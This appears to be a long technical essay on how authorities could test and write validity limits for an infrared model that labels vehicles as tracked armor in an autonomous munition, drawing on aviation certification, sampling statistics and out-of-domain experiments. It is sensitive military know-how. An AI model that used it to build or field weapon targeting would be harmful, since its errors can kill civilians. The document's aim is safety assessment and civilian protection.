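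The mix of vehicles can matter more than the weather. Suppose the model mislabels 0.5 percent of cars, trucks and buses as tracked armor, but 15 percent of bulldozers. If bulldozers make up 2 percent of the non-targets in the tests, the overall misidentification rate is about 0.8 percent. At a construction site where they make up 40 percent, it is 6.3 percent. If the limits listed each type with its own rate, a planner could predict this increase. The list should also name types that the developer never tested, such as combine harvesters or the tracked machines that groom ski slopes.

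The amount of civilian traffic affects the share of "tracked armor" labels that are wrong, but it doesn't affect the misidentification rate. A commander could therefore set a separate rule for civilian traffic, much as an airline sets landing minima.

The limits can't cover decoys in the same way, because a decoy works only when the other side fails to recognize it, and operators can't obey a limit on something they don't recognize. The authority could still record that the tests included, for example, two kinds of heated inflatable tank and no others. Camouflage nets mostly cause the model to miss tanks, but a tarpaulin over a farm trailer may have the same soft outline as a net over a tank, so the tests should also include covered civilian vehicles.

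Civil aviation engineers sort such variables differently. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses three groups: environmental parameters such as weather, operational parameters such as altitude and pitch, and system health, which covers wear and failed sensors. System health is easy to overlook for a munition, which might fly with a scratched lens. The scheme has no separate group for an opponent who deliberately alters the scene.

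### A grid of 72 cells

Four of the candidates form the grid:

| Variable | Bands | Number of bands |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 1–2 km, 2–5 km, 5–10 km, over 10 km | 4 |
| Range | 500–1,000 m, 1,000–2,000 m, 2,000–3,000 m | 3 |
| Viewing angle below the horizontal | 10–30°, 30–60°, 60–90° | 3 |
| Background | Open ground; built-up or wooded ground | 2 |

number of cells = 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72

Each cell is one combination of conditions, such as visibility of 2 to 5 kilometers, a range of 1,000 to 2,000 meters, an angle of 30 to 60 degrees and open ground. The developer measures the misidentification rate in every cell, and the authority approves the cells where the rate is acceptable. The maximum approved range can therefore vary with the other conditions. It might be 3,000 meters in clear air over open ground and 1,000 meters in haze over a town.

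The grid omits time of day, rain, snow, engine heat and the direction the vehicle faces, all of which could affect the label. If the developer added four times of day, three ground states (dry, wet and snow-covered), hot and cold engines, and three headings (front, side and rear), the grid would grow to 72 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3, or 5,184 cells. Separate results for ten types of non-target would bring it to 51,840, and every cell needs enough trials to support a rate.

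The practical course is to leave most of these variables out of the grid and vary them within each cell. Each rate then holds for the mix of conditions in the tests. If all the tests took place in July, July is in effect an unstated limit, and the authority should either state it or ask for winter tests.

Averaging within a cell can also hide a high error rate, such as the invented model's 8 percent on buses at 1,500 meters. If that rate holds from 1,400 to 1,600 meters, the rate elsewhere is 1 percent, and the developer spreads the tests evenly from 1,000 to 2,000 meters, the cell's rate is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.4 percent. An operator at 1,500 meters would face an error rate more than three times as high. Narrower distance bands would reveal the problem but add cells.

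### How civil aviation defines the domain of a trained model

The car industry introduced the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which engineers design an automated function to work and show that it does. Aviation has adopted the term for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains its version in a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*.

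EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which restates them in more detail for the part that contains the trained model. The ODD can include properties of the sensor, such as a camera's brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. For the infrared model, range in meters would belong to the operational domain and pixels along the vehicle to the ODD, and the pixel formula connects the two.

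The applicant first describes how people will use the system, in what conditions and with what limitations, then defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the operational domain, if it has one. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Finally, specialists in the wider system and in the model review whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. They also review conditions defined in words, such as the season. For a targeting model, "built-up or wooded ground" would be one of these conditions.

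The model's domain can be smaller than the system's. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, an aircraft must be able to take off from airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few records of such takeoffs to train a model. They therefore start the model's domain at sea level, and other parts of the system have to prevent inputs from lower altitudes from reaching it. If an army wanted to use the munition over snow and the model had no approval for snow, a software block or a person would have to prevent the model from being used there.

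Kaakai and colleagues also require correct behavior at the edges of the domain, where one parameter is at its extreme, and at the corners, where several are. They exclude corners that can't occur, such as a takeoff at zero speed and 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. A developer who tested only the middle of each cell in the infrared model's grid would miss the corner that combines 1 kilometer of visibility, 3,000 meters of range and a 10-degree viewing angle.

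These methods were still in development in late 2026. The 2024 concept paper is guidance, and EASA calls its methods for showing compliance neither definitive nor detailed. It covers only models that developers freeze before approval, in systems that assist people or work under their oversight. *Proposed Issue 03*, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until August 12, extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. A munition that chose and struck targets by itself would resemble these more automated systems, although EASA's rules concern civil aviation and would not apply to it.

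Binding rules are further off. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes NPA 2025-07, its proposal of November 10, 2025, as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

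Industry is writing its own standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, through SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that set technical standards for aviation. It is based partly on the work of Kaakai and colleagues. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. Committee slides, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE planned to publish the supporting information a year later, in June 2027.

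Developers may need that information. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticizes EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's use into requirements for the trained part. It lists defining the two domains among the key remaining challenges.

### Features that nobody has named

The main objection to validity limits is that people write them using variables they have thought of, while the network may depend on something else. Two scenes can then fall in the same cell and look alike to the crew, yet the network can have very different error rates on them.

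Suppose many of the training images of tanks came from one army base, where the tanks stood on thick concrete pads that stayed warm after sunset. The network has learned to raise its score for tracked armor when it detects a warm rectangle under a vehicle. It mislabels 1 percent of buses on ordinary roads as tracked armor, and 20 percent of buses on warm concrete. In the tests for one built-up cell, 5 percent of the buses stood on warm concrete, so the measured rate was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 percent, and the authority approved the cell.

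A crew sends the munition over a bus depot one evening. Visibility, range, viewing angle and background are all within the limits, but every bus is parked on concrete, and the model labels one in five as tracked armor. The crew followed the rules and the authority reported its test results accurately, but nobody knew that the concrete affected the model's labels.

Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for such data, which fall inside the domain as written but would fall outside it if the engineers had included another parameter. Their example is a flight envelope described only by altitude and Mach number, without air temperature. In warmer air the same true speed gives a lower Mach number, so a model can receive an input that looks ordinary and respond as if the airplane were in different conditions. An aerodynamicist would think to check temperature, but nothing would prompt the developer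 of the infrared model to consider concrete.

They warn that monitoring during use may not detect novelty, since engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have made it a parameter. That argument goes slightly too far, because some software can flag an unfamiliar image without anyone specifying what is unfamiliar. But such software might well not flag the images from the depot, since warm concrete was common in the training images.

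The objection would be much weaker if the developer could draw test images at random from the scenes where the munition will be used. Warm concrete would then appear as often in the tests as in use, whether or not anyone had noticed it, and the average error rate would be about right. A developer who tests before a war, perhaps in another country, can't do that, and even a correct average would be little help at the depot.

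### Coverage analysis

One reply is to check systematically that the tests cover the whole domain, as EASA wants the test data to do. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this coverage. They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

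They divided each input into bins: 100 for the altitude difference between the aircraft, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until closest approach, and 9 for the system's previous advice. This made 55,296,000 combinations. Holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and merging the nine kinds of advice reduced the total to 192,000.

They next removed combinations that could not lead to a near collision. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. A near collision means a vertical separation below 100 feet. Ten seconds before closest approach, the largest altitude difference that still matters is therefore

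100 + 3,200 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 633 feet

They also dropped cases where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations. Their 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6 percent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The useful result was a list of the combinations still to test.

The developer of the infrared model could use the same reasoning. A munition's height is its range multiplied by the sine of the viewing angle. If the munition could not climb above 1,500 meters, it could not view a vehicle at 60 degrees or steeper from 2,000 meters away, because that would require a height of at least 1,732 meters. The developer could then delete 8 of the 72 cells. The invented munition can fly higher, so all 72 remain. The low coverage in the VerticalCAS data suggests that even half a million hours of combat drone video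 could leave many cells empty.

The method finds gaps only among variables that someone has chosen. In the VerticalCAS example, fixing or merging variables cut the number of combinations by a factor of 288, and the physical argument cut it by a further factor of 2.5. Covering every remaining combination would still reveal nothing about an encounter with a climbing aircraft.

Stefani and colleagues regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient. A combination counts as covered once a single test falls inside it, even if the model gave the wrong answer. Their method also excludes purely categorical variables, so the developer would have to replace "open" and "built-up" with a numerical scale. The method applies to the conditions as engineers describe them, which may differ from the patterns a network has learned. Even if all 72 cells were full of test images, the model could still give an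 unexpected result at the depot.

They suggest extending the check to those learned patterns. A developer could group test images that produce similar activity inside the network and look for groups with many errors. Someone might then notice that the mislabeled buses all stood on concrete. Grouping the images this way could reveal a feature nobody had named, but only if the test images included enough examples of it.

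### Limits on the image itself

The developer could also set limits on the network's input images. The munition's software might withhold a label unless the vehicle was at least 12 pixels long, its temperature differed from the ground's by at least 2°C, and blur was below a set value.

Limits on image contrast solve the problem with smoke and fog, because the software measures the contrast that reaches the camera. They can also catch a dirty lens, a vibrating mount or the loss of contrast at dusk without anyone having to identify the cause. They are less useful for planning, since the crew learns whether the image is good enough only after the munition is in the air. An authority would probably want both a visibility limit for deciding whether to launch and a contrast limit for deciding whether to trust a label.

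Image limits protect against poor pictures, but the bus on the depot's warm concrete may appear large, sharp and high in contrast. The picture would then pass every check, and the model would still misclassify it. The developer could add a limit on the temperature of the ground under the vehicle, but only after someone had discovered that it mattered.

### Narrower permitted uses

Authorities can also approve fewer uses. EASA suggests that regulators ask an applicant, "What should the system not be used for?" For the infrared model, the answer might be towns, depots, building sites and any region or season absent from the tests.

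This reply goes further than the others because it can work even if nobody identifies the feature. A ban on use over built-up ground would have kept the munition away from the depot, even though the authority did not know about the concrete problem. Limiting use to open country in one region in summer also lets the developer collect test images that closely resemble the scenes where the model will be used. There will usually be fewer civilians nearby when the model is wrong, too.

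Approving a weapon only for empty fields is still an incomplete solution. A farmyard or a disused airstrip can have a concrete pad too, and the boundaries of permitted use are themselves named conditions like any others. The restriction also makes the weapon much less useful, since armies often fight in and around towns, and a commander under pressure may see little point in a weapon that is not approved for use there.

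EASA also restricts uses in aviation. Under the 2024 guidance, it will initially accept machine learning only outside the highest assurance levels, which apply to components whose errors could have the worst consequences. An airliner has many less critical tasks for a trained model, but the infrared model has only one task, and an error in it can kill the people on a bus. The nearest equivalent to EASA's restriction would be to use the label to direct an operator's attention to a vehicle and require the operator to identify it independently before the munition dives.

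## How many trials a limit needs and how much margin to leave

An authority must decide how much testing each cell of the grid needs, however narrowly it draws the permitted uses. A trial is one non-target, such as a bus, that the model labels in the cell's conditions. A good model rarely makes errors, so a short test will often contain none. That result proves little, because a model that mislabels one bus in ten would also get through 20 trials without an error about 12 percent of the time.

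### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the model mislabels a share p of the non-targets in a cell. It labels any one of them correctly with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probability of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)^n. The authority chooses a rate it will not accept, such as 1 percent, and requires enough trials that a model this bad would pass at most 5 percent of the time:

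(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) = 2.996 ÷ 0.01005 ≈ 298.1

A developer needs 299 trials without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the misidentification rate is below 1 percent. For small rates, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate, so a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 error-free trials, and the Python library `reliability` gives the same number.

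The 95 percent is how often the test rejects bad models, not the probability that a model which passed has a rate below 1 percent. If a developer submitted 100 different models, all with a rate of exactly 1 percent, about five would pass, though none of them would have a rate below 1 percent.

Good models can fail, too. One with a true rate of 0.1 percent would make at least one error in 299 trials about 26 percent of the time. The authority can allow for bad luck by accepting a few errors in a longer test. ReliaSoft uses this more general calculation for one-shot systems such as missiles, which either work or fail at launch. With one error allowed, the condition becomes

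(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

and the smallest n that satisfies it at 1 percent is 473.

| Errors allowed | Trials per cell | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes | Trials for 72 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 21,528 |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 34,056 |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 45,216 |

A model's error rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. The invented infrared model mislabels 1 percent of non-targets in clear air, so it would fail any of these tests about 95 percent of the time. The developer would have to improve the model or persuade the authority to accept a higher error rate.

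### Ways to need fewer than 21,528 trials

A test team that ran 40 independent trials a day would need 538 days for the row of the table that requires the fewest trials. Eighteen of the 72 cells require visibility of 1 to 2 kilometers, so about 135 of those days would have to be hazy or foggy. These trials cover only non-targets, so the team would need more trials, with tanks, to find out how often the model misses a tank.

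Even with 21,528 trials, some cells could pass by luck, because each carries its own 5 percent risk of doing so. If the true rate were 1 percent everywhere, three or four of the 72 cells would probably pass. To keep the chance of approving any such cell below 5 percent, the authority could divide the 5 percent equally among the cells. Each cell would then need 724 clean trials, or 52,128 in all.

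Pooling cells is the simplest way to save trials. Merging the three bands of viewing angle leaves 24 groups, which need 7,176 trials at 299 each. The result describes only the average over the three bands. Each band contributes about 100 trials, and 100 clean trials alone show only that the rate is below 3 percent. Pooling is safe if the rate is about the same in every band, but the developer would have to test each band to know that.

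A developer could simulate images of fog on demand, but simulated images are useful as evidence only if the network responds to them as it would to real ones. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, measured something close to this at the Dutch research organization TNO. They converted ordinary color drone photographs into synthetic infrared images and used them to train vehicle detectors. The detectors were scored by mean average precision, a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding vehicles and outlining them accurately, and penalizes false alarms. On one set of real infrared images, a detector with no training images from that setting scored 50.8. Synthetic images from the best conversion method raised the score to 60.1, and real infrared images raised it to 67.5. Another method sometimes moved the vehicles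 within the picture, and the score fell to 46.3.

A color photograph does not record whether an engine has been running, so any engine heat in the converted image is a guess. Eker and colleagues used the images for training, but the missing information would also matter in testing, because a simulated bus with the wrong hot spots might be easier to label than a real one.

Real trials could check the simulation, as they do for automatic landing, but a right or wrong label provides much less information than a measured touchdown point. If a developer needed 299 real trials to confirm a simulated rate of 1 percent, the simulation would not have saved any trials. Comparing the network's scores on matching real and simulated scenes would take fewer trials, but this assumes that agreement on ordinary scenes extends to the rare ones where the score crosses the threshold.

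Sequential tests save trials by letting the team stop early, but the team must fix the stopping rule in advance. Suppose it plans a 299-trial test that allows no errors, sees one error, and decides to continue to 473 trials because a 473-trial test allows one. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

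A sound rule might pass a cell after 350 trials without an error. If exactly one error has occurred by then, the team continues to 514 trials, and a second error at any point fails the cell. A model with a 1 percent error rate passes just under 5 percent of the time. A model at 0.1 percent passes 91 percent of the time and takes about 380 trials on average, compared with up to 473 in the fixed test. A model at 5 percent reaches its second error after about 40 trials on average. These figures assume that the difficulty of the trials stays the same throughout the test. If the easy buses come first, the team may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

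The largest saving comes from a statistical model that connects the cells. Logistic regression, for example, could assign a separate effect to each band of visibility, range and angle and to each type of background:

log odds of an error = baseline + visibility effect + range effect + angle effect + background effect

This method has nine unknown numbers instead of 72, and every trial helps to estimate several of them. It assumes that each condition multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor, whatever the other conditions are. Suppose the error rate is 0.2 percent in clear air at short range, haze multiplies the odds by 4, and long range multiplies them by 3. The formula then predicts a rate of 2.3 percent for haze at long range. But the true rate could be 10 percent if small, blurred vehicles cause errors that neither haze nor distance causes alone. The method also can't estimate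 the effects if the test produces no errors.

An authority could reasonably use such a formula to decide where to test most heavily, but approving an untested cell based on the formula's prediction of a low rate would be much harder to defend.

### Why 300 video frames can be worth 19 trials

Successive video frames are not independent trials, because they show the same bus on the same road, with the same warm engine and the same weather. If the network misclassifies the wheels as tracks in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A camera recording 30 frames a second can therefore collect 300 frames in ten seconds without completing the test of one cell.

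The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 when frames from one pass over a vehicle are no more alike than frames from different passes, and 1 when every frame in a pass gives the same result. With m frames in each pass,

effective number of trials = total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Medical researchers use the same formula when they study patients in groups, and even a weak correlation can mean a trial needs many more patients. In an example from *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, a correlation of only 0.019 among 50 referrals from each practice almost doubles the number needed.

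Video frames are probably much more alike than patients. Suppose the infrared model labels 300 frames without an error, 30 from each of 10 passes, and the correlation within a pass is 0.5. The effective number of trials is 300 ÷ 15.5, or about 19. With that number in the zero-failure rule, the upper bound on the misidentification rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/19.4) ≈ 14 percent

A report that counted every frame as a trial would put the bound at 1 percent.

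Longer recordings hardly help. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which studies how many human ratings it takes to compare AI models, derives a limit for observations from a single cluster. If the number of independent observations needed, multiplied by the correlation ρ, is 1 or more, no amount of data from that cluster is enough. At a correlation of 0.5, one pass is equivalent to at most two independent trials, and ten passes to at most 20. To match 299 independent trials, the team would need at least 150 passes, or 155 if each has 30 frames.

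The BMJ article describes estimating the correlation as the main difficulty. A clean test makes this harder, because the correlation concerns how errors cluster and there are no errors to examine. A cautious authority would count each pass as one trial, so ten clean passes would show only that the error rate is below 26 percent.

If the test does contain errors, the developer can calculate the uncertainty by resampling. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of AI models that predict what happens next in a scene, had 27,000 trials from only 704 videos. The researchers drew 704 videos at random, with repeats allowed, kept all the trials from each video together, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95 percent of the results as their interval. The method would fail on a test with no errors, because every resample would also have no errors and the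 interval would have zero width.

They also asked whether the video was the right unit to count, since the 704 videos featured only 352 actors. The developer of the infrared model would face the same question at several levels. If all 155 passes were over the same 12 buses, they might provide little more evidence about buses in general than 12 trials would, however many days the team flew.

### Why margin is harder to define than for airspeed

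A jet's speed margin is measured in knots, but a targeting model can leave its tested conditions in many ways. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes, lists some that a recognizer should withstand. They include changes of pose, moving parts such as a turret, damage or other changes of shape, objects that hide part of the target, noise and deliberate jamming. These have no common unit, so 500 meters of spare range cannot be converted into an allowance for foliage in front of a truck.

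An authority could leave a margin in the error rate, for instance by requiring proof that the rate is no higher than 1 percent when a commander could tolerate 2 percent. That would cover small differences between the tests and the field, but not a twentyfold rise like the one on the bus depot's warm concrete.

The developer can also leave a margin in the conditions. Suppose the developer tested the model down to 1 kilometer of visibility, and weather stations sometimes report values 30 percent too high. A reported 1.3 kilometers could then be a true 1 kilometer, so the limit in the operator's manual should be at least 1.3 kilometers. This margin is like the allowance for instrument error in an airspeed limit, and it is the easiest part of the total margin to justify.

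It is harder to allow for conditions that really are worse than those in the tests. The authority would have to know how quickly the error rate rises as conditions worsen, and recent experiments suggest it can rise abruptly.

### Experiments outside the training conditions

Besides testing synthetic images, Eker and colleagues measured how an infrared detector performs in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained it on infrared images from three collections of drone footage, then tested it on new images from those collections and on images from two collections it had never seen.

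| Test images | Detector's score | Score after adding real training images from the two new collections |
|---|---|---|
| The three training collections | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| Kust4K, with a similar viewpoint | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| VTUAV, from a drone flying at 5–20 meters | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The drones in the training footage mostly flew at 40 to 120 meters, so vehicles in VTUAV looked larger and the camera saw them from a different angle. Training on images from the new settings recovered much of the loss, so the detector had mainly lacked examples. Even color photographs of the new scenes, converted to gray, raised the scores by more than 8 points, though they contained no heat information. Eker and colleagues attribute a substantial part of that gain to the scenes' viewpoints, backgrounds and vehicle sizes. This supports putting range, angle and background in the infrared model's grid. But the collections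 differ in camera, height and scene at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) separated the vehicle from its background. A network learned to name 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil, and was then tested on the same types around factories, in towns and in woodland. It correctly identified 96.8 percent of held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent of images from the new scenes.

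To find out why, Shaya trained other copies of the network with part of each image blacked out. With the vehicle removed, the network could still name 75.6 percent of the vehicles in the training scenes from the ground around them. In the new scenes it named 6.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. With the background removed instead, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 percent. The background had therefore become misleading, as it did at the invented bus depot. This control takes only two extra training runs, so an authority could ask for it with any application.

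Broader training on radar images did not appear to help. When Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, which had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, the network scored 16.8 percent in the new scenes. In tests on familiar scenes, it relied on the background more than the original network did.

Viewing angle mattered almost as much. In a separate experiment, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. But even with the same 15-degree gap, a network trained at 30 degrees was correct on 71 percent of images at 45 degrees, while one trained at 45 degrees was correct on only 42 percent at 60. A 15-degree margin would therefore protect the user much better at the lower angles than at the higher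 ones.

Shaya also tested the network on vehicle types missing from part of the training data. Thirty types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and ten had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network correctly identified those ten types 9 percent of the time, down from 22 percent when no type had training images at that angle. It labeled 89.5 percent of their images as one of the other 30 types. The infrared model has only two labels, so it would have to assign one of them to a combine harvester even if its training data contained none.

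These figures are not estimates for the infrared model, because radar differs from thermal imaging and choosing among 40 vehicle types is much harder than separating tracked armor from everything else. They are also of little use for judging the effects of weather. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which describes the images Shaya used for these tests, reports that most of the flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. The figures also leave out the effect of changing sensors, which *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) names among the main obstacles to reliable infrared detection. An authority would need the loss in performance measured for each camera. Public data are unlikely to provide that measurement for military vehicles, because large labeled infrared collections are lacking, which *YOLOatr* (2025) attributes to confidentiality.

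### Testing just outside the limits

Without a theory of how the error rate grows, the developer can measure it a short way past each limit. For a range limit of 3,000 meters, the developer would add a band from 3,000 to 3,500 meters. The authority might accept a weaker result there, such as an error rate below 3 percent, which takes 99 error-free trials per cell. With four bands of visibility, three of angle and two backgrounds, the extra band adds 24 cells and 2,376 trials. A similar band below the visibility limit, from 0.5 to 1 kilometer, adds 18 cells and 1,782 trials.

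If the rate in an outer band is too high, the authority moves the limit inward and the team tests around the new limit. This would catch a sudden rise just beyond a single limit, but it wouldn't cover an operator who exceeds the range and visibility limits together. It also works only for variables with a scale, because a category such as "open ground" has no band just outside it.

Shaya suggests a different precaution for viewing angle. The angle of each image is usually available, so the system can calculate its distance from the nearest angle for which it has examples of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to a human analyst when that distance is large. The infrared munition could do the same with its height and attitude.

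### How small drones qualify by flying without failure

The FAA can certify small drones through "durability and reliability" testing, which resembles the zero-failure rule. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which the drone will operate and must then fly it in those conditions without a serious failure. Only drones the FAA considers low-risk are eligible. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, lists the criteria, which include a kinetic energy of no more than 25,000 foot-pounds, flight at or below 400 feet, no flight over open-air crowds, and at most 20 drones per pilot.

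One applicant was Wing, whose Hummingbird delivery drone weighs about 15 pounds and cruises at up to 68 knots. At that speed its kinetic energy is roughly 3,000 foot-pounds, well below the ceiling. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) required Wing to test the whole flight envelope, including weight, balance, temperature, wind, weather and the number of drones per pilot, and the worst combinations of these. No flight was allowed to end in a loss of control, a crash, an escape from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

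Several of the rules would suit a targeting model almost unchanged. Once a drone begins the tests, the manufacturer must report all of its flights, including the bad ones. The drone must go through the same handling and shipping as drones in service, and it can't get extra maintenance. The supporting equipment must meet the minimum specification without exceeding it. For the infrared model, this last rule would mean testing with the worst camera the approval allows.

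Industry and pilots disagreed about how strict the tests should be. The Small UAV Coalition, which represents drone companies, argued that a failure should not automatically reset the test hours to zero if the manufacturer had found and corrected the cause. The FAA kept the power to reset them, depending on how much redesign the failure required. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted a numerical standard and suggested one failure per billion flight hours. The FAA answered that its criteria would keep the drones safe without a prescribed failure rate, given their size, speed, altitude and operating limits.

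The arithmetic shows what such a standard would demand. If serious failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

A thousand flight hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate below one per billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours.

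Failure-free hours support a claim about the average over the flights in the test program. If 20 of the 1,000 hours were flown in strong wind, the bound for those conditions alone is 15 failures per 100 hours. The rule on adverse combinations ensures some flying in those conditions, but not necessarily enough to support a low failure rate. The hours also provide no evidence about conditions outside the declared envelope. For example, if the manufacturer has not shown protection against lightning, the drone's flight manual must prohibit flight in weather likely to produce lightning.

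The FAA does require one test beyond a limit. The drone must remain controllable at 5 percent over its maximum weight, or about three quarters of a pound extra for the Hummingbird. The pilots' association thought this too little and asked for at least 10 percent. The FAA replied that historical data supported 5 percent as a minimum.

In practice the route was slow. ASSURE's researchers followed several manufacturers for 23 months. The FAA's early estimate had been 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests, partly because requirements changed along the way. One change was to how the number of test hours was set, which had originally depended on how many people lived below.

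The FAA may soon certify fewer drones this way. Its proposed Part 108 rule, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, would replace case-by-case certification with "airworthiness acceptance" under industry standards, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review four days before its December 7 deadline.

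A developer who wanted to use failure-free flying for the infrared model would have to count trials of the model rather than flight hours. Ten hours over empty fields add to a drone's record but include no trials, because there are no vehicles to label. The count would also have to start after the developer had stopped adjusting the network, or it would combine results from different models. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) similarly assumes that a drone's design is complete and stable before the demonstration begins.

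Labeling errors would also be harder to notice than a drone crash, because a wrong label on a distant bus looks the same as a right one. Someone therefore has to identify each vehicle independently before its trial can count. The test team can do that with vehicles it has parked itself, but often can't with vehicles on a wartime road, so hours of apparently trouble-free use there would add little to the evidence.

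## Writing limits so that crews read them correctly

After testing, someone has to write up the figures for operators who never saw the tests. If those operators misread the figures, the testing is wasted. In one survey, airline pilots split almost evenly over whether a crosswind figure in their manuals was a limit. Many pilots also wrongly believed that below a certain speed they could move the controls in any way without breaking the airplane.

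### The FAA's drafting rules

The FAA's guidance on flight manuals dates from 2012, and its undated proposed revision, AC 25.1581-1A, still appears to be a draft. A draft change to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, written after September 2025, lists the 2012 edition as current. The revision is also missing from the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, which lists drafts with comment deadlines in December 2026.

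In the draft revision, the FAA wants each limitation to be explicit and short, in the active voice, with a clear boundary. It recommends words such as "must" and "prohibited" for limitations. Other sections of the manual should avoid those words, because a reader who finds "must" in a procedure could mistake it for an unwritten limitation.

A limitation should also require the flight crew or the operator (an airline, for example) to act, not describe the aircraft's shortcomings. For example, the FAA's sample entry on engine icing requires the crew to have the engine ice protection on whenever icing conditions exist or the crew expects them. Under the entry's definition, icing conditions exist in flight when the aircraft measures an air temperature of 10°C or below and there is visible moisture, such as cloud, rain, snow, or fog with visibility of a mile or less. A pilot can check that with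 a thermometer and a look out of the window, without knowing how ice forms inside an engine.

The FAA also wants the limitations section kept short, because unnecessary information makes the essential entries less prominent. For the same reason, manufacturers should not repeat operating regulations that apply anyway. A page for the infrared model would therefore leave out the rules of engagement. Copying some of them might lead a reader to think the others did not apply.

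Any limitation the FAA imposes should come from a regulation or another certification decision, such as a special condition, an exemption or an airworthiness directive (a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition). If it comes from one of those three, the flight manual should name the source so that nobody removes the limitation by mistake in a later revision. An editor of a targeting model's manual who found an unexplained ban on using the model on vehicles seen from directly overhead might well remove it as excessive caution. A note that the model had failed its tests at that angle would prevent this.

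Limits should use the same units as the instruments. Airspeed limits, for example, should be in the same terms and units as the airspeed indicator. Likewise, if the infrared model's operator sees range in meters on the screen, the range limit should be in meters, even though the network's performance depends on pixels.

### Limitations, procedures, warnings, cautions and notes

The FAA separates several kinds of entry that ordinary readers might lump together as safety instructions. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

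| Entry | FAA definition | Example for the infrared model |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | The approved bounds of operation | The operator must not use the label beyond 2,000 meters. |
| Procedure | A step-by-step method for a specific task | The steps for checking a "tracked armor" label |
| Warning | A procedure or technique that may lead to injury or death if the crew does not follow it | Look for a blade or bucket before accepting a "tracked armor" label. |
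| Caution | A procedure or technique that may lead to equipment damage if the crew does not follow it | Keep the camera pointed away from the sun. |
| Note | A procedure or technique that needs special emphasis | Use the weather station nearest the search area. |

Because a munition is designed to injure people, the authority would have to specify that the definition of a warning for a weapon covers injury to civilians and friendly forces.

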